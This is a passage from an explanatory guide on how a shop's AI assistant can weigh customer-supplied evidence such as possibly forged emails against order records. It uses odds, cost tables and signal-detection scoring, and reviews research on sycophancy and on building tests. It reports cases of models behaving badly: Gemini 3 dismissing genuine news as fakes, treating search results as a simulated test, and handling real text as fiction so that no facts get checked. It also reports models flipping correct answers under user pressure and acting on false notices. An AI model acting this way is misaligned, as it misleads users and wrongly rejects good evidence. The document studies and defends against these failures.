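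Two pages can also have the same owner even if their text differs. The 150 domains of the Pravda network, for example, belong to one operation. In a dispute over a shop's return period, the signs of a shared owner are more modest, such as the same contact address, company name in the small print or advertising account in the pages' code. Sharing a hosting company or page template is almost no evidence of a shared owner, since huge numbers of unrelated sites do. Owners can hide their names, so finding no link lowers *c*, but not to zero.

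The last step is to count origins instead of pages and to ask how whoever wrote each one could know. Ten forum posts that repeat one customer's remark count as one remark, and ten pages that repeat an announcement on the shop's own site count as one announcement. But that announcement had a ratio of 40 in the earlier example, so it is worth more than two independent pages by strangers, whose combined ratio is 16. Small shops' seasonal offers usually spread this way, with other pages copying one notice. Reducing many pages to one origin therefore need not hurt an honest customer, as long as the assistant reads the origin.

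If the assistant can't trace the pages any further, it should take *c* from the table instead of choosing between 64 and 4. For three pages on unfamiliar sites with no shared errors and no known owners, *c* might be 0.5, which gives 16%. Where the figures came from a builder's own records, even a rough measurement of how often pages about the shop turn out to be copies would be better than a guess. The assistant must also leave out pages that quote its own earlier answers, such as a forum post in which a customer reports that the chatbot agreed to 90 days, because such a page originates in the dispute itself.

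## Deciding what to believe and what to tell the user

An assistant can also reject genuine evidence. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its Gemini 3 model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying it out and told it the date. It answered that the year was 2024. According to the news site BusinessGhana, Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

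Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, eventually noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. When he turned it on, Gemini 3 found that his headlines were true, including ones about Warren Buffett's last big investment before retirement and a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini 3's pre-training data ended in 2024 and its search tool was off, so all its information about 2025 came from the person whose claim it was disputing. It could not confirm the articles and treated that as evidence that they were fake. A true story from after the training data ends is as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one, so unfamiliarity is almost no evidence of forgery (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

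The starting odds should also have favoured Karpathy. Companies release a model months after its training data end, and people keep using it long afterwards, so a model should expect the date to be later than the last events it learned about. The forgery rate must also be low, because hardly anyone would fake a set of newspaper articles to win an argument about what year it is.

The images were genuine, so the "dead giveaways" Gemini 3 pointed to were not signs of forgery. The loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study made the same mistake when they complained about uneven backgrounds that the original bank statements also had. A model that has already classed an image as fake can write a plausible list of flaws to match, so the list adds little evidence of forgery.

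Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's copies of search results but accepted the same headlines when its own tool fetched them. The search worked because he could not have planted those stories on news sites around the world. The story is Karpathy's own account of a single conversation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Other denials of recent events

Gemini's previous version had made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's forum, a developer wrote that the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine in its reasoning. When the developer asked what day it was, the model apologised for the error and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that after Karpathy's story spread, other people described arguing with language models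 about facts such as who held political office.

Turning on search does not always prevent the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, gives several examples from Gemini 3 Pro with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model named the right person, although its reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire". Asked about a talk show that the US vice president had hosted, it reasoned that the results were probably simulated and that somebody was testing it. Putting the date in the prompt is the obvious remedy, but when this prompt gave it as 12 February 2026, the model took it as further evidence of a test.

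The post's author found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, but spent extra time and computation getting there. The newsletter article *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports something closer to a real failure. The model was editing a nonfiction text about recent events in AI, and its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario". An assistant that does this may edit the prose well without checking any facts.

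Nobody has established the cause. One reader of the February post wondered whether training against prompt injection makes a model suspicious of any strange claim about its situation. This is plausible, since attackers often need the model to accept something odd, but it is a guess. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to teach models explicitly that search results will at some point surprise them, as news would surprise a person who had spent months in a cave. A builder can put a sentence to that effect beside the date in the developer's instructions, and then test whether it helps. These reports all concern Gemini models from 2025, and people tend to post such conversations because they are funny, so they are weak evidence of how common the error is in other assistants.

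A shop's assistant can make the same mistake even if it has the year right. If its policy text dates from spring, the text won't include a genuine December extension, and the assistant may wrongly doubt a customer who reports it, as happened to Karpathy.

### Settling the coat dispute

After the customer's email, which had a likelihood ratio of 5, the assistant's odds that the return period is 90 days were 5 to 49, a probability of 9%. Suppose the shop's order system stores the return terms of each sale, only staff can change them, and its records are right 99% of the time. The system then shows 90 days for 99% of sales with a 90-day period and for 1% of sales with a 30-day period. A record of 90 days therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99, and a record of 30 days has a ratio of 1/99.

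| What the record gives | Odds of 90 days | Probability of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet consulted | 5 / 49 | 9% |
| 30 days | 5 / 49 × 1/99 = 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 90 days | 5 / 49 × 99 = 10.1 | 91% |

A record with 99% accuracy still leaves a 9% doubt because most customers who send such an email are wrong. If 5,400 customers send one and 500 of them are right, the record shows 90 days for 495 of those 500 and, by mistake, for 49 of the 4,900 who are wrong. So 49 of the 544 customers whose record shows 90 days, or 9%, have made a false claim.

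The email still counts after the assistant has seen the record. Without the email, a record of 90 days would have raised the probability from 2% to only 67%.

The calculation assumes that the record can be wrong independently of the other evidence. If the shop fills it in automatically from the policy text the assistant already has, a record of 30 days adds no evidence. A record of 90 days would also be weaker evidence if an employee had entered it after reading the customer's email.

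### When the action should not follow the belief

At 9%, the assistant should believe that the period is 30 days. Whether it should refuse the refund also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop £40, because it gets the coat back and can resell it at a discount. A wrong refusal costs £200, counting the customer's loss and the shop's lost business. Suppose also that asking an employee costs £5 and the employee always finds the right answer.

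The expected cost of a refund is £40 times the chance that the period is 30 days, and the expected cost of a refusal is £200 times the chance that it is 90 days.

| Probability of 90 days | Refund now | Refuse now | Ask an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | £36 | £19 | £5 |
| 0.1% | £40 | £0.20 | £5 |
| 91% | £3.60 | £182 | £5 |

At 9%, the assistant should ask an employee, even though it is fairly confident. Once it has seen the record, it no longer needs to ask, whichever figure the record gives.

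If no employee is available, refunding is cheaper on average than refusing whenever the probability that the claim is true exceeds 40 / (40 + 200), or about 17%. That probability is 34% for a customer whose email appears in the shop's mail log, so by this calculation the customer should get the refund even though the claim is probably false. But a shop that pays out on probably false claims will attract more of them, so a wrong refund costs more than £40 and the threshold should be higher than 17%.

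The comparison can mislead if the builder leaves out some of the losses. If the shop ignored the customer's loss and assumed that a refused customer would simply leave, it might put the cost of a wrong refusal at £20. With a 9% chance that the refusal is wrong, the expected cost of refusing would then be less than £2, and the assistant would never ask anybody. For a patient asking about a dose in a pasted discharge note, the greater danger is endorsing a wrong dose. A 91% chance that the dose is right is far too low to endorse it when a call to the pharmacist takes a few minutes.

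The assistant should tell the customer what it believes, even when it grants a request that this belief doesn't support. If the shop refunds the coat as a favour, the assistant should write that the period was 30 days and that the shop is making an exception. If it says the period is 90 days, the customer may repeat that figure to others, and the conversation may end up among the files the assistant searches.

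### Four kinds of reply

**Accepting the claim** fits when an independent check supports it, as when the order record gives 90 days. For example:

> You're right, and I gave you the wrong figure. The record for your order gives 90 days, so I've started the refund.

The reply names the record because the record settled the matter. Thanking the customer for the screenshot would suggest that a screenshot is enough evidence. The assistant can skip the check when the user has nothing to gain and little depends on the claim, as with the printer's error code.

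**A conditional answer** suits a user who knows whether the document is genuine and who would bear the consequences of a false one. A tenant who pastes a clause from a lease wants to know what it means, and has no reason to deceive the assistant about it:

> If this clause is in the lease you signed, your landlord has to give you two months' notice.

The assistant does not need to estimate a forgery rate here. A conditional answer works less well when the assistant itself pays out, because the condition is in dispute. It may still help an employee who takes over the case, but the condition must be complete. "If this email is genuine, you can return the coat" is wrong, because even a confirmed email brings the probability to only 34%. The assistant should write "if the shop sent this email and it covers your order".

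**Keeping the answer while naming what would change it** is usually right at 9%:

> The policy I have gives 30 days, so I can't approve the refund yet. I can't verify a screenshot, but if you forward the original email, I can check whether the shop sent it and what it covers.

The assistant must ask for evidence that an honest customer can supply and that comes through a route the customer doesn't control. It should also be ready to change its answer if the evidence checks out. If a customer forwards a signed original that covers the coat and the assistant then finds another reason to refuse, its offer to reconsider was false. When the customer has nothing more to supply, the assistant should check the claim itself or pass the case to staff. Gemini 3 could have told Karpathy that its training data ended in 2024, that it could not search, and that he might well be right about the date.

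**Keeping the answer without reserve** fits when the record gives 30 days:

> I checked the order record and the policy. The 30-day return period for your order has ended, so I can't refund the coat.

With a 0.1% chance that the assistant is wrong, adding "it's possible that I'm mistaken" would be true, but it would encourage the customer to keep arguing over a settled point. The customer should still have a way to reach an employee, since roughly one in a thousand such customers is right. The assistant also should not ignore new evidence because it has given a firm answer, which is the error in the dogmatism paradox. If the customer returned with an email from the manager who had changed the record that morning, the assistant would have to check the record again.

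### Doubting a document without accusing the customer

An assistant may have good reason to reject a customer's claim but not to call the customer a forger. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, about 20 of the 98 emails from customers with false claims were genuine but misleading, so an accusation of forgery would be wrong about one time in five even after the order record has confirmed the 30-day return period. Before the assistant checks the record, the accusation would be wrong more often, and some of the people wrongly accused would also be owed a refund. Accusing the customer also wouldn't help the shop, because the refund depends on the return period and not on who wrote the email.

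The assistant can tell a customer what it is unable to verify. For example, it can say "I can't tell from a picture who sent an email," which is true of every customer's screenshot. It often has no basis for saying "This email doesn't look authentic," which is a judgement about one customer.

A specific mismatch is worth mentioning because an honest customer may be able to explain it. The assistant might write, "The order number in this email is different from the one on your account. Could it be about another purchase?" This question doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. But pointing out each flaw also tells a forger what to fix, so for a large refund it may be better to tell the customer which record will decide the case and leave the flaws for staff to examine.

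The polite reply must also be honest. If the assistant has read the screenshot, it should not claim that it can't open images to avoid an awkward conversation. It should not offer an innocent explanation that it has already ruled out, or promise that staff will look at the email if nobody will.

### How plainly the assistant should disagree

A correction that is too soft can leave the user with the wrong belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned questions from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge into 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones.

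Some prompts asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers, and neither asked for a correction. Some prompts also named a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a colleague or a friend.

The researchers then checked another model's labels against those of native speakers and had it mark the phrases that rejected or endorsed each statement. When the user asked for material, 65.3% of the replies pushed back at all. Models objected less to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend. Of all replies to these requests, 29.4% mixed objections with praise or agreement, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Mixed replies tended to put the agreement first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three.

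To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers recruited 300 people online who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to the student. Depending on the group, the replies contained a direct refutation, an indirect objection, agreement followed by an indirect objection, or agreement alone. Among English and German speakers, only the direct refutation reliably led people to rate the statements as less accurate.

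| Readers and type of reply | False statements rated inaccurate afterwards |
|---|---|
| English speakers, indirect objection | 28.7% |
| English speakers, direct refutation | 46.7% |
| German speakers, indirect objection | 28.6% |
| German speakers, direct refutation | 43.8% |

Even a direct refutation left more than half of the ratings uncorrected, probably in part because the reply containing it was long and technical. Among Chinese speakers, however, only replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection significantly changed ratings. These participants reported more education than the others, so the difference may not come from the language.

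None of these readers had made the false statement or stood to gain from it. A customer who wants a refund has a reason to read an indirect objection as a yes, so the problem may be worse in a dispute. The experiment also used only false statements, so it did not measure the harm that plain wording does when the assistant is wrong. Readers who are convinced by a direct refutation will presumably be convinced by a mistaken one too, which is a reason to be direct about exactly what the assistant has established.

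For the coat, this means giving the answer and its basis first, and expressing doubt only about the part that is uncertain. "The policy gives 30 days, and I can't confirm this email" does this. "That's a helpful email, and return periods can vary, although the standard policy may suggest otherwise" leaves the customer to guess the answer. A conditional answer should start with the condition, because someone who reads only "you can return the coat" will take it as a promise. It should then explain what applies until somebody has checked the condition.

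The researchers also tried to make models object more often by starting each output with "Wait a minute". The models then objected to more false statements, in some cases as often as when they were directly asked whether a statement was true. But some models also objected to more true statements, so greater resistance to users again meant rejecting more good information.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

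Both developers publish how they want their models to treat the people and texts they encounter. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, Claude should treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public and the operator as a relatively trusted employer, but trust neither unconditionally. Claude may rely on the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of low-quality websites.

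A builder still has to judge the text a tool returns separately from the tool itself. A search tool can work perfectly and still return a page that the customer wrote an hour ago. The order record deserves the same trust as a reliable tool, but the wiki should be trusted about as much as the people who can edit it.

An operator can give the assistant more specific instructions about how much to trust users. Anthropic gives the example of an operator who tells Claude to trust users' claims about their occupations. A shop can instead limit trust by telling the assistant to treat pasted emails and screenshots as unverified and to base refunds on the order record.

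OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the ranking of instructions. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the 2025 version, in which untrusted data came last and the model ignored it by default. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" and notes that the new list of risks includes manipulation by third parties.

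Like the rules against injected instructions, this ranking does not settle how far to believe a document. Other parts of OpenAI's rules are more relevant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Infobae reports that users may ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not adopt one merely because it expects them to like it. The new version also lets the model use a person's earlier priorities when comparing job offers, if it states its assumptions and lets the person correct them. A conditional reply about a pasted lease similarly states its assumption and leaves the user free to correct it.

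In one example from the new Spec, the user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says the model must still stop in some cases because of the bank details. This precaution makes sense because anyone can imitate an invoice and the payment is hard to recover.

In another of the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. If models follow this rule, a customer who sends an AI agent to argue for a refund can't rely on the agent to make up a false claim, but could still give it a forged email to pass on.

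thezvi describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and contrasts it with Anthropic's, which emphasises character. Anthropic says it generally prefers judgement to strict rules, but that firm rules make more sense in some cases, such as when errors would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

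Refunds meet at least the last condition, because any customer who learns that a convincing email can change the assistant's mind has a reason to fake one. Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. A shop can therefore let the assistant judge what to tell the customer, but have the refund software check the order record before paying, whatever the assistant concluded from the conversation.

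## Testing an assistant for giving in and for refusing good evidence

An assistant that ignores every email gets a perfect score on a test made up only of forgeries, so a useful test must also count the genuine customers the assistant turns away.

Pooling every change of answer into one figure exaggerates how often a model gives in, because the figure includes corrections. According to *PARROT* (2025), another test of how models respond to pressure, most of the changes that *SycEval* counted as sycophancy were from a wrong answer to a right one.

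In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the same models. They wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or changes to a schedule, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for doing so. The researchers repeated the test with a warning about false information.

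| Model | False notices acted on, no warning | False, with warning | Genuine notices acted on, no warning | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning stopped Gemini 3.6 Flash from acting on 22 of every 100 false notices and 41 of every 100 genuine ones. A test with only false notices would have made the warning look like a clear success.

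### Resisting users and using good sources

Shapira and colleagues explain in the most detail why the two errors move together. To make the wrong answers tempting in their exam-question experiment, they used the options most plausible to another model, Llama-3.3-70B. The endorsement came from the user, a friend the user had asked, an expert, a reference work, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool.

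A friend's endorsement influenced the models less than the user's did, and a lookup tool's result was among the strongest influences. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's option.

The models did not seem to be seeking the user's approval. In one experiment, researchers told the models either that the user would see their answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. To check that the models understood who would see the answer, the researchers added a side task in which the best choice depended on it.

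Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but it made less distinction between the user and a source described as reliable. It followed the source 27% of the time and the user 21%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Sonnet 5 followed the source 98% of the time and the user 78%, a gap of 20 points. The source was right only half the time, so these figures measure how much each model relies on the way a source is described, not how well it tells true claims from false ones.

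The researchers used a milder and a firmer system prompt to reduce sycophancy, and these prompts made models follow both users and reliable sources less. The milder prompt told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claim was correct. The firmer one told it to put truth above approval and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Across these prompts and a method that adjusts the model's internal signals, the drop in following users and the drop in following reliable sources correlated at 0.90 in two small open models, close to the figure for the frontier models.

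The prompts had other drawbacks. Under the milder prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 62.4% to 37.2%, even though nobody was disputing its answers. The prompts also helped least when the user gave a reason, as a customer with a document does. The milder prompt cut Llama's flips from 57.4% to 21.8% against bare statements, but when the user attached an argument, it cut them only from 89.7% to 79.2%, and the firmer prompt made no difference.

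### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The correlation could be a coincidence of how these models answer, so Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in the weights (the parameters) of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of the model's sycophantic answers and how much it would disturb ordinary answers. They left the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers unchanged and zeroed the 1,000 others with the largest estimated effect on sycophancy, about one in ten million. None of the examples they used to select the weights included an outside source.

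On new questions with the same wording, Llama's flip rate fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed nothing, and performance on most other tasks stayed close to the original. But the model also followed reliable sources less, including when they were right.

The study reports how far each claim moved the log-odds of the answer it endorsed. A shift in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the ratio that the model implicitly gave the claim follows directly:

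| Claim put to Llama-3.1-8B | Implied likelihood ratio, original model | After zeroing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses the right answer | 369 | 19 |
| User endorses a wrong answer | 268 | 38 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 464 | 17 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 659 | 48 |

For comparison, a source that is right nine times in ten on questions with four options deserves a ratio of 27, because it names the right option 90% of the time and any particular wrong one about 3% of the time. A user who is right half the time deserves a ratio of 3. The original model therefore gave both far too much weight. Zeroing the weights brought the reliable source's ratio closer to 27, so some of the lost updating had been excessive. The user's ratio remained much too high, and updating toward right answers fell more than updating toward wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave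 even larger ratios, above 10,000 after the intervention.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources. In Llama, 39% of the selected weights were the same as before, and in Qwen, 30%. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70%, respectively, while selecting weights for plain factual recall recovered about 1%. The overlap is too large to be chance, but most of the weights differed, so a more precise intervention may be possible, though nobody has yet produced one.

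### Room to reason

Every prompt in the behavioural experiments asked the model to return only the option letter. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested whether such limits matter. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. Lee capped the model's next reply at a short or a long token limit and recorded its final answer. The table compares the two limits on the same questions for three of the models.

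| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
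| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, academic subjects | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With longer replies, the models corrected many more mistakes and abandoned right answers about as often or somewhat more. Lee concludes that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from cutting models off before they finish reasoning. With short replies, adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal signals stopped it from abandoning right answers (from 6.1% to zero) but also eliminated nearly all corrections (from 13.8% to 1.5%).

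This weakens the case that the trade-off is unavoidable but doesn't disprove it. Lee ran most of the adjustments with almost no room for the model to reason, so it is unknown whether the same adjustment would be more selective with full replies. The user also supplied no evidence, only a question mark, which gives a model much less to reason about than a forged email.

Lee's figures also explain why a good overall result can be bad for a shop. The change in accuracy after a challenge is

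share of wrong first answers × correction rate − share of right first answers × surrender rate

When challenged, Qwen3-4B with long replies corrects 43.2% of its wrong first answers and changes 13.6% of its right ones to wrong ones. Challenges therefore help only if fewer than 76% of first answers are right, since 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6) is 0.76. In the coat dispute, the assistant's first answer is right 98% of the time. At the same two rates, challenging 100 of those answers would correct fewer than 1 and spoil about 13.

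### Users against sensors

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, seem to contradict the finding that credible sources outrank users. They gave four open models sensor readings that supported one answer and a user's statement that supported another. For example, a smartwatch records walking while its wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. Each of the 252 cases had four possible answers, and the sensors were always right.

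| Model | Motion readings: followed sensors | Motion readings: followed user | Health data: followed sensors | Health data: followed user | Health data: followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 90% | 5% | 12% | 83% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 10% | 38% |

The motion readings were raw numbers, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801. The health data had labels and personal baselines, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65. The models followed the user almost every time with the motion readings and much less often with the health data. With smart-home logs, which name the rooms, three of the four models followed the sensors about 10% of the time, and the largest followed them 38% of the time.

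In the motion experiments, the models could hardly interpret the sensor data. Given that data alone, they answered 28.6% to 40.5% of questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The user's sentence was therefore the only usable evidence, so "trusting users over sensors" is a misleading description of the results. Zhang, Qin and Chen attribute them to an encoding limitation, not a judgement about credibility. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the expert or tool stated its answer in words that any model could read, so the two studies do not conflict on this point.

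The sensor study also fits the finding that the user's approval matters little. Its Llama model had not been trained to please users, yet it still followed them 90% of the time.

But readability may not explain everything. When the researchers translated the sensor data into words, Llama's accuracy across all four sets of cases rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at 15.1%. Both models still did worse than guessing, either because the translations were poor or because small models give a user's plain statement too much weight. The proposed fix, which reduces the user's influence inside the model, raised accuracy on the motion readings from almost zero to between 21.9% and 27.5%, about the same as guessing.

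A shop can have the same problem with its own records. If the order system returns "RP=3" to mean a 90-day return period, the assistant may accept the customer's claim simply because it is written in sentences. The software should send "Return period for this order: 90 days", and any test should begin by checking that the assistant answers correctly from the record alone.

### Building the test cases

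To measure both errors, a builder needs cases where the assistant's first answer is right and cases where it is wrong. The shop can give the assistant the current policy text in half of the cases and an outdated one in the other half, with the correct period in the order record. The periods should vary, for example between 14, 45, 60 and 90 days, because with only two possible answers, an assistant that always picked the opposite of the customer's document would seem to weigh evidence well. Qwen3-VL-8B may have done this with the forged prescriptions.

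The test then needs a genuine document for every true claim and a forged one of the same length, layout and quality for every false claim. If the forgeries look cruder, the assistant can pass by noticing crude documents. But when the documents look equally good, the assistant cannot tell from them alone who is right, so the test must also supply the shop's mail log and order record, with entries that match each case. Without these records, the test would measure only how willing the assistant is to believe emails in general.

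Two further kinds of case test whether the assistant considers more than an email's authenticity. In one, the customer sends a real email about a different purchase. In the other, the customer is entitled to a 90-day return period but has lost the email confirming it and forged a replacement. In both cases, the correct outcome depends on the return period that applies to the purchase.

The builder should present the same claims as pasted text, a screenshot, a web page and a wiki entry. Everything else should stay the same, because small differences in wording can change the result by more than the effect under study. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that naming an answer in the challenge, instead of only doubting the model's, raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. Moving an instruction about the reply's format from the challenge to the original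 question raised the rate of giving in by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another, on the same questions. Timing also changes the result, so the test should include evidence that arrives with the question and evidence that arrives after the answer.

### Running the conversations

Simulated customers should press their claims for several turns, and those with true claims should press as hard as those with false ones. Otherwise the assistant could learn that insistence is a sign of a false claim. For long exchanges, *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) counts the turns before the model first changes its position and the total number of times it changes position. An assistant that gives in at the fifth message has a different problem from one that gives in at the first, and the remedy may be as simple as passing the case to staff after the third message.

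The simulated customer must also be able to respond when the assistant asks for more evidence. If the assistant asks for the original email, the honest customer forwards it in 80% of cases, as in the earlier example, and the forger cannot. Without this step, the test's builder would have to count a sensible request for evidence as either refusing or giving in.

The score should come from the final answer and the refund software's log, whatever doubts the assistant expressed along the way. Kanaan and colleagues found that models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower on a seven-point credibility scale. Removing the rating step raised the share of false notices acted on from 29% to 48% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and from 75% to 98% for Llama-3.1-8B. A builder who asks for such a rating during the test but not in the shop will therefore get too favourable a result.

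The builder should keep the exact system prompt with the results, since one sentence in it changed flip rates in opposite directions in the prescription experiment. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to judge whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt stated what share of them did. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the rest, they gave nearly the same answer to every text at either share. After the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, five of six models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as the study's benchmark. Telling a shop's assistant that many emails are forged could cause a similar overreaction.

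Testers need to run each case more than once. A model that gives in one time in five will seem never to give in if the tester records only its most likely reply, so *Are You Sure You're Sure?* sampled 20 replies for each item. The length limit also needs to be high enough for the model to finish its reply. In Lee's test, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply off and 12.4% when it did not.

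Finally, staff who handle returns should decide the same cases with the same records. Each person should see only one version of a case, so that nobody remembers their answer to the other. A few people should also read the assistant's replies and write down whether they would expect a refund, because a refusal that customers read as a promise is a failure for the shop even if the software correctly withheld the money. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the tests they reviewed measured how people perceive a sycophantic reply.

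### Scoring both errors

The test measures the share of true claims the assistant accepts and the share of false claims it accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains changes in these rates by the assistant's sensitivity, which is how well it tells true claims from false ones, and its criterion, which is how much support it requires before it agrees. Raising the criterion lowers both rates.

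*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, uses the standard formula for sensitivity, which applies here as

sensitivity = z(share of true claims granted) − z(share of false claims granted)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means that the assistant grants true and false claims equally often.

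The table shows invented results for three assistants. The costs are for the 108 customers in the earlier example who send an email, of whom ten are right and 98 are wrong. A wrong refund costs £40 and a wrong refusal costs £200.

| Assistant | False claims granted | True claims granted | Sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 85% | 1.88 | £1,084 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 0.17 | £2,284 |
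| C | 5% | 10% | 0.36 | £1,996 |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | £2,000 |

A and B have the same surrender rate, so a test that counts only surrenders would score them equally. But B costs the shop more than twice as much as A, and more than refusing everyone would. The same test would rank C above A. C saves the shop £4 compared with an assistant that never reads the emails.

The two rates also help to diagnose a change in a model's behavior. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) says that if both rates rise together, the model has probably become more inclined to say yes, while a rise in wrong acceptances with a fall in right ones suggests that it has become worse at telling the cases apart. The warning made Gemini 3.6 Flash act on fewer notices of both kinds, and its sensitivity, by the formula above, fell from 1.78 to 1.43. Although the warning had improved the models'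 credibility ratings, it seems to have made Gemini less likely to act on any notice without making it better at choosing which ones to act on.

The sensitivity formula assumes that the evidence for true and false claims varies by the same amount. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this does not hold for language models, so a change in willingness to grant claims can by itself move the score somewhat. A builder should therefore publish both rates alongside the score. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z value. The usual correction adds half a case to the number granted and one case to the total, so 0 in 100 counts as about 0.5%.

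If an assistant gives in to 20% of 100 false claims, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. To tell whether a new prompt has cut that rate from 20% to 15%, a shop needs to test each version on roughly 900 false claims. It also needs enough true claims to notice if the assistant has started turning away customers who are right.
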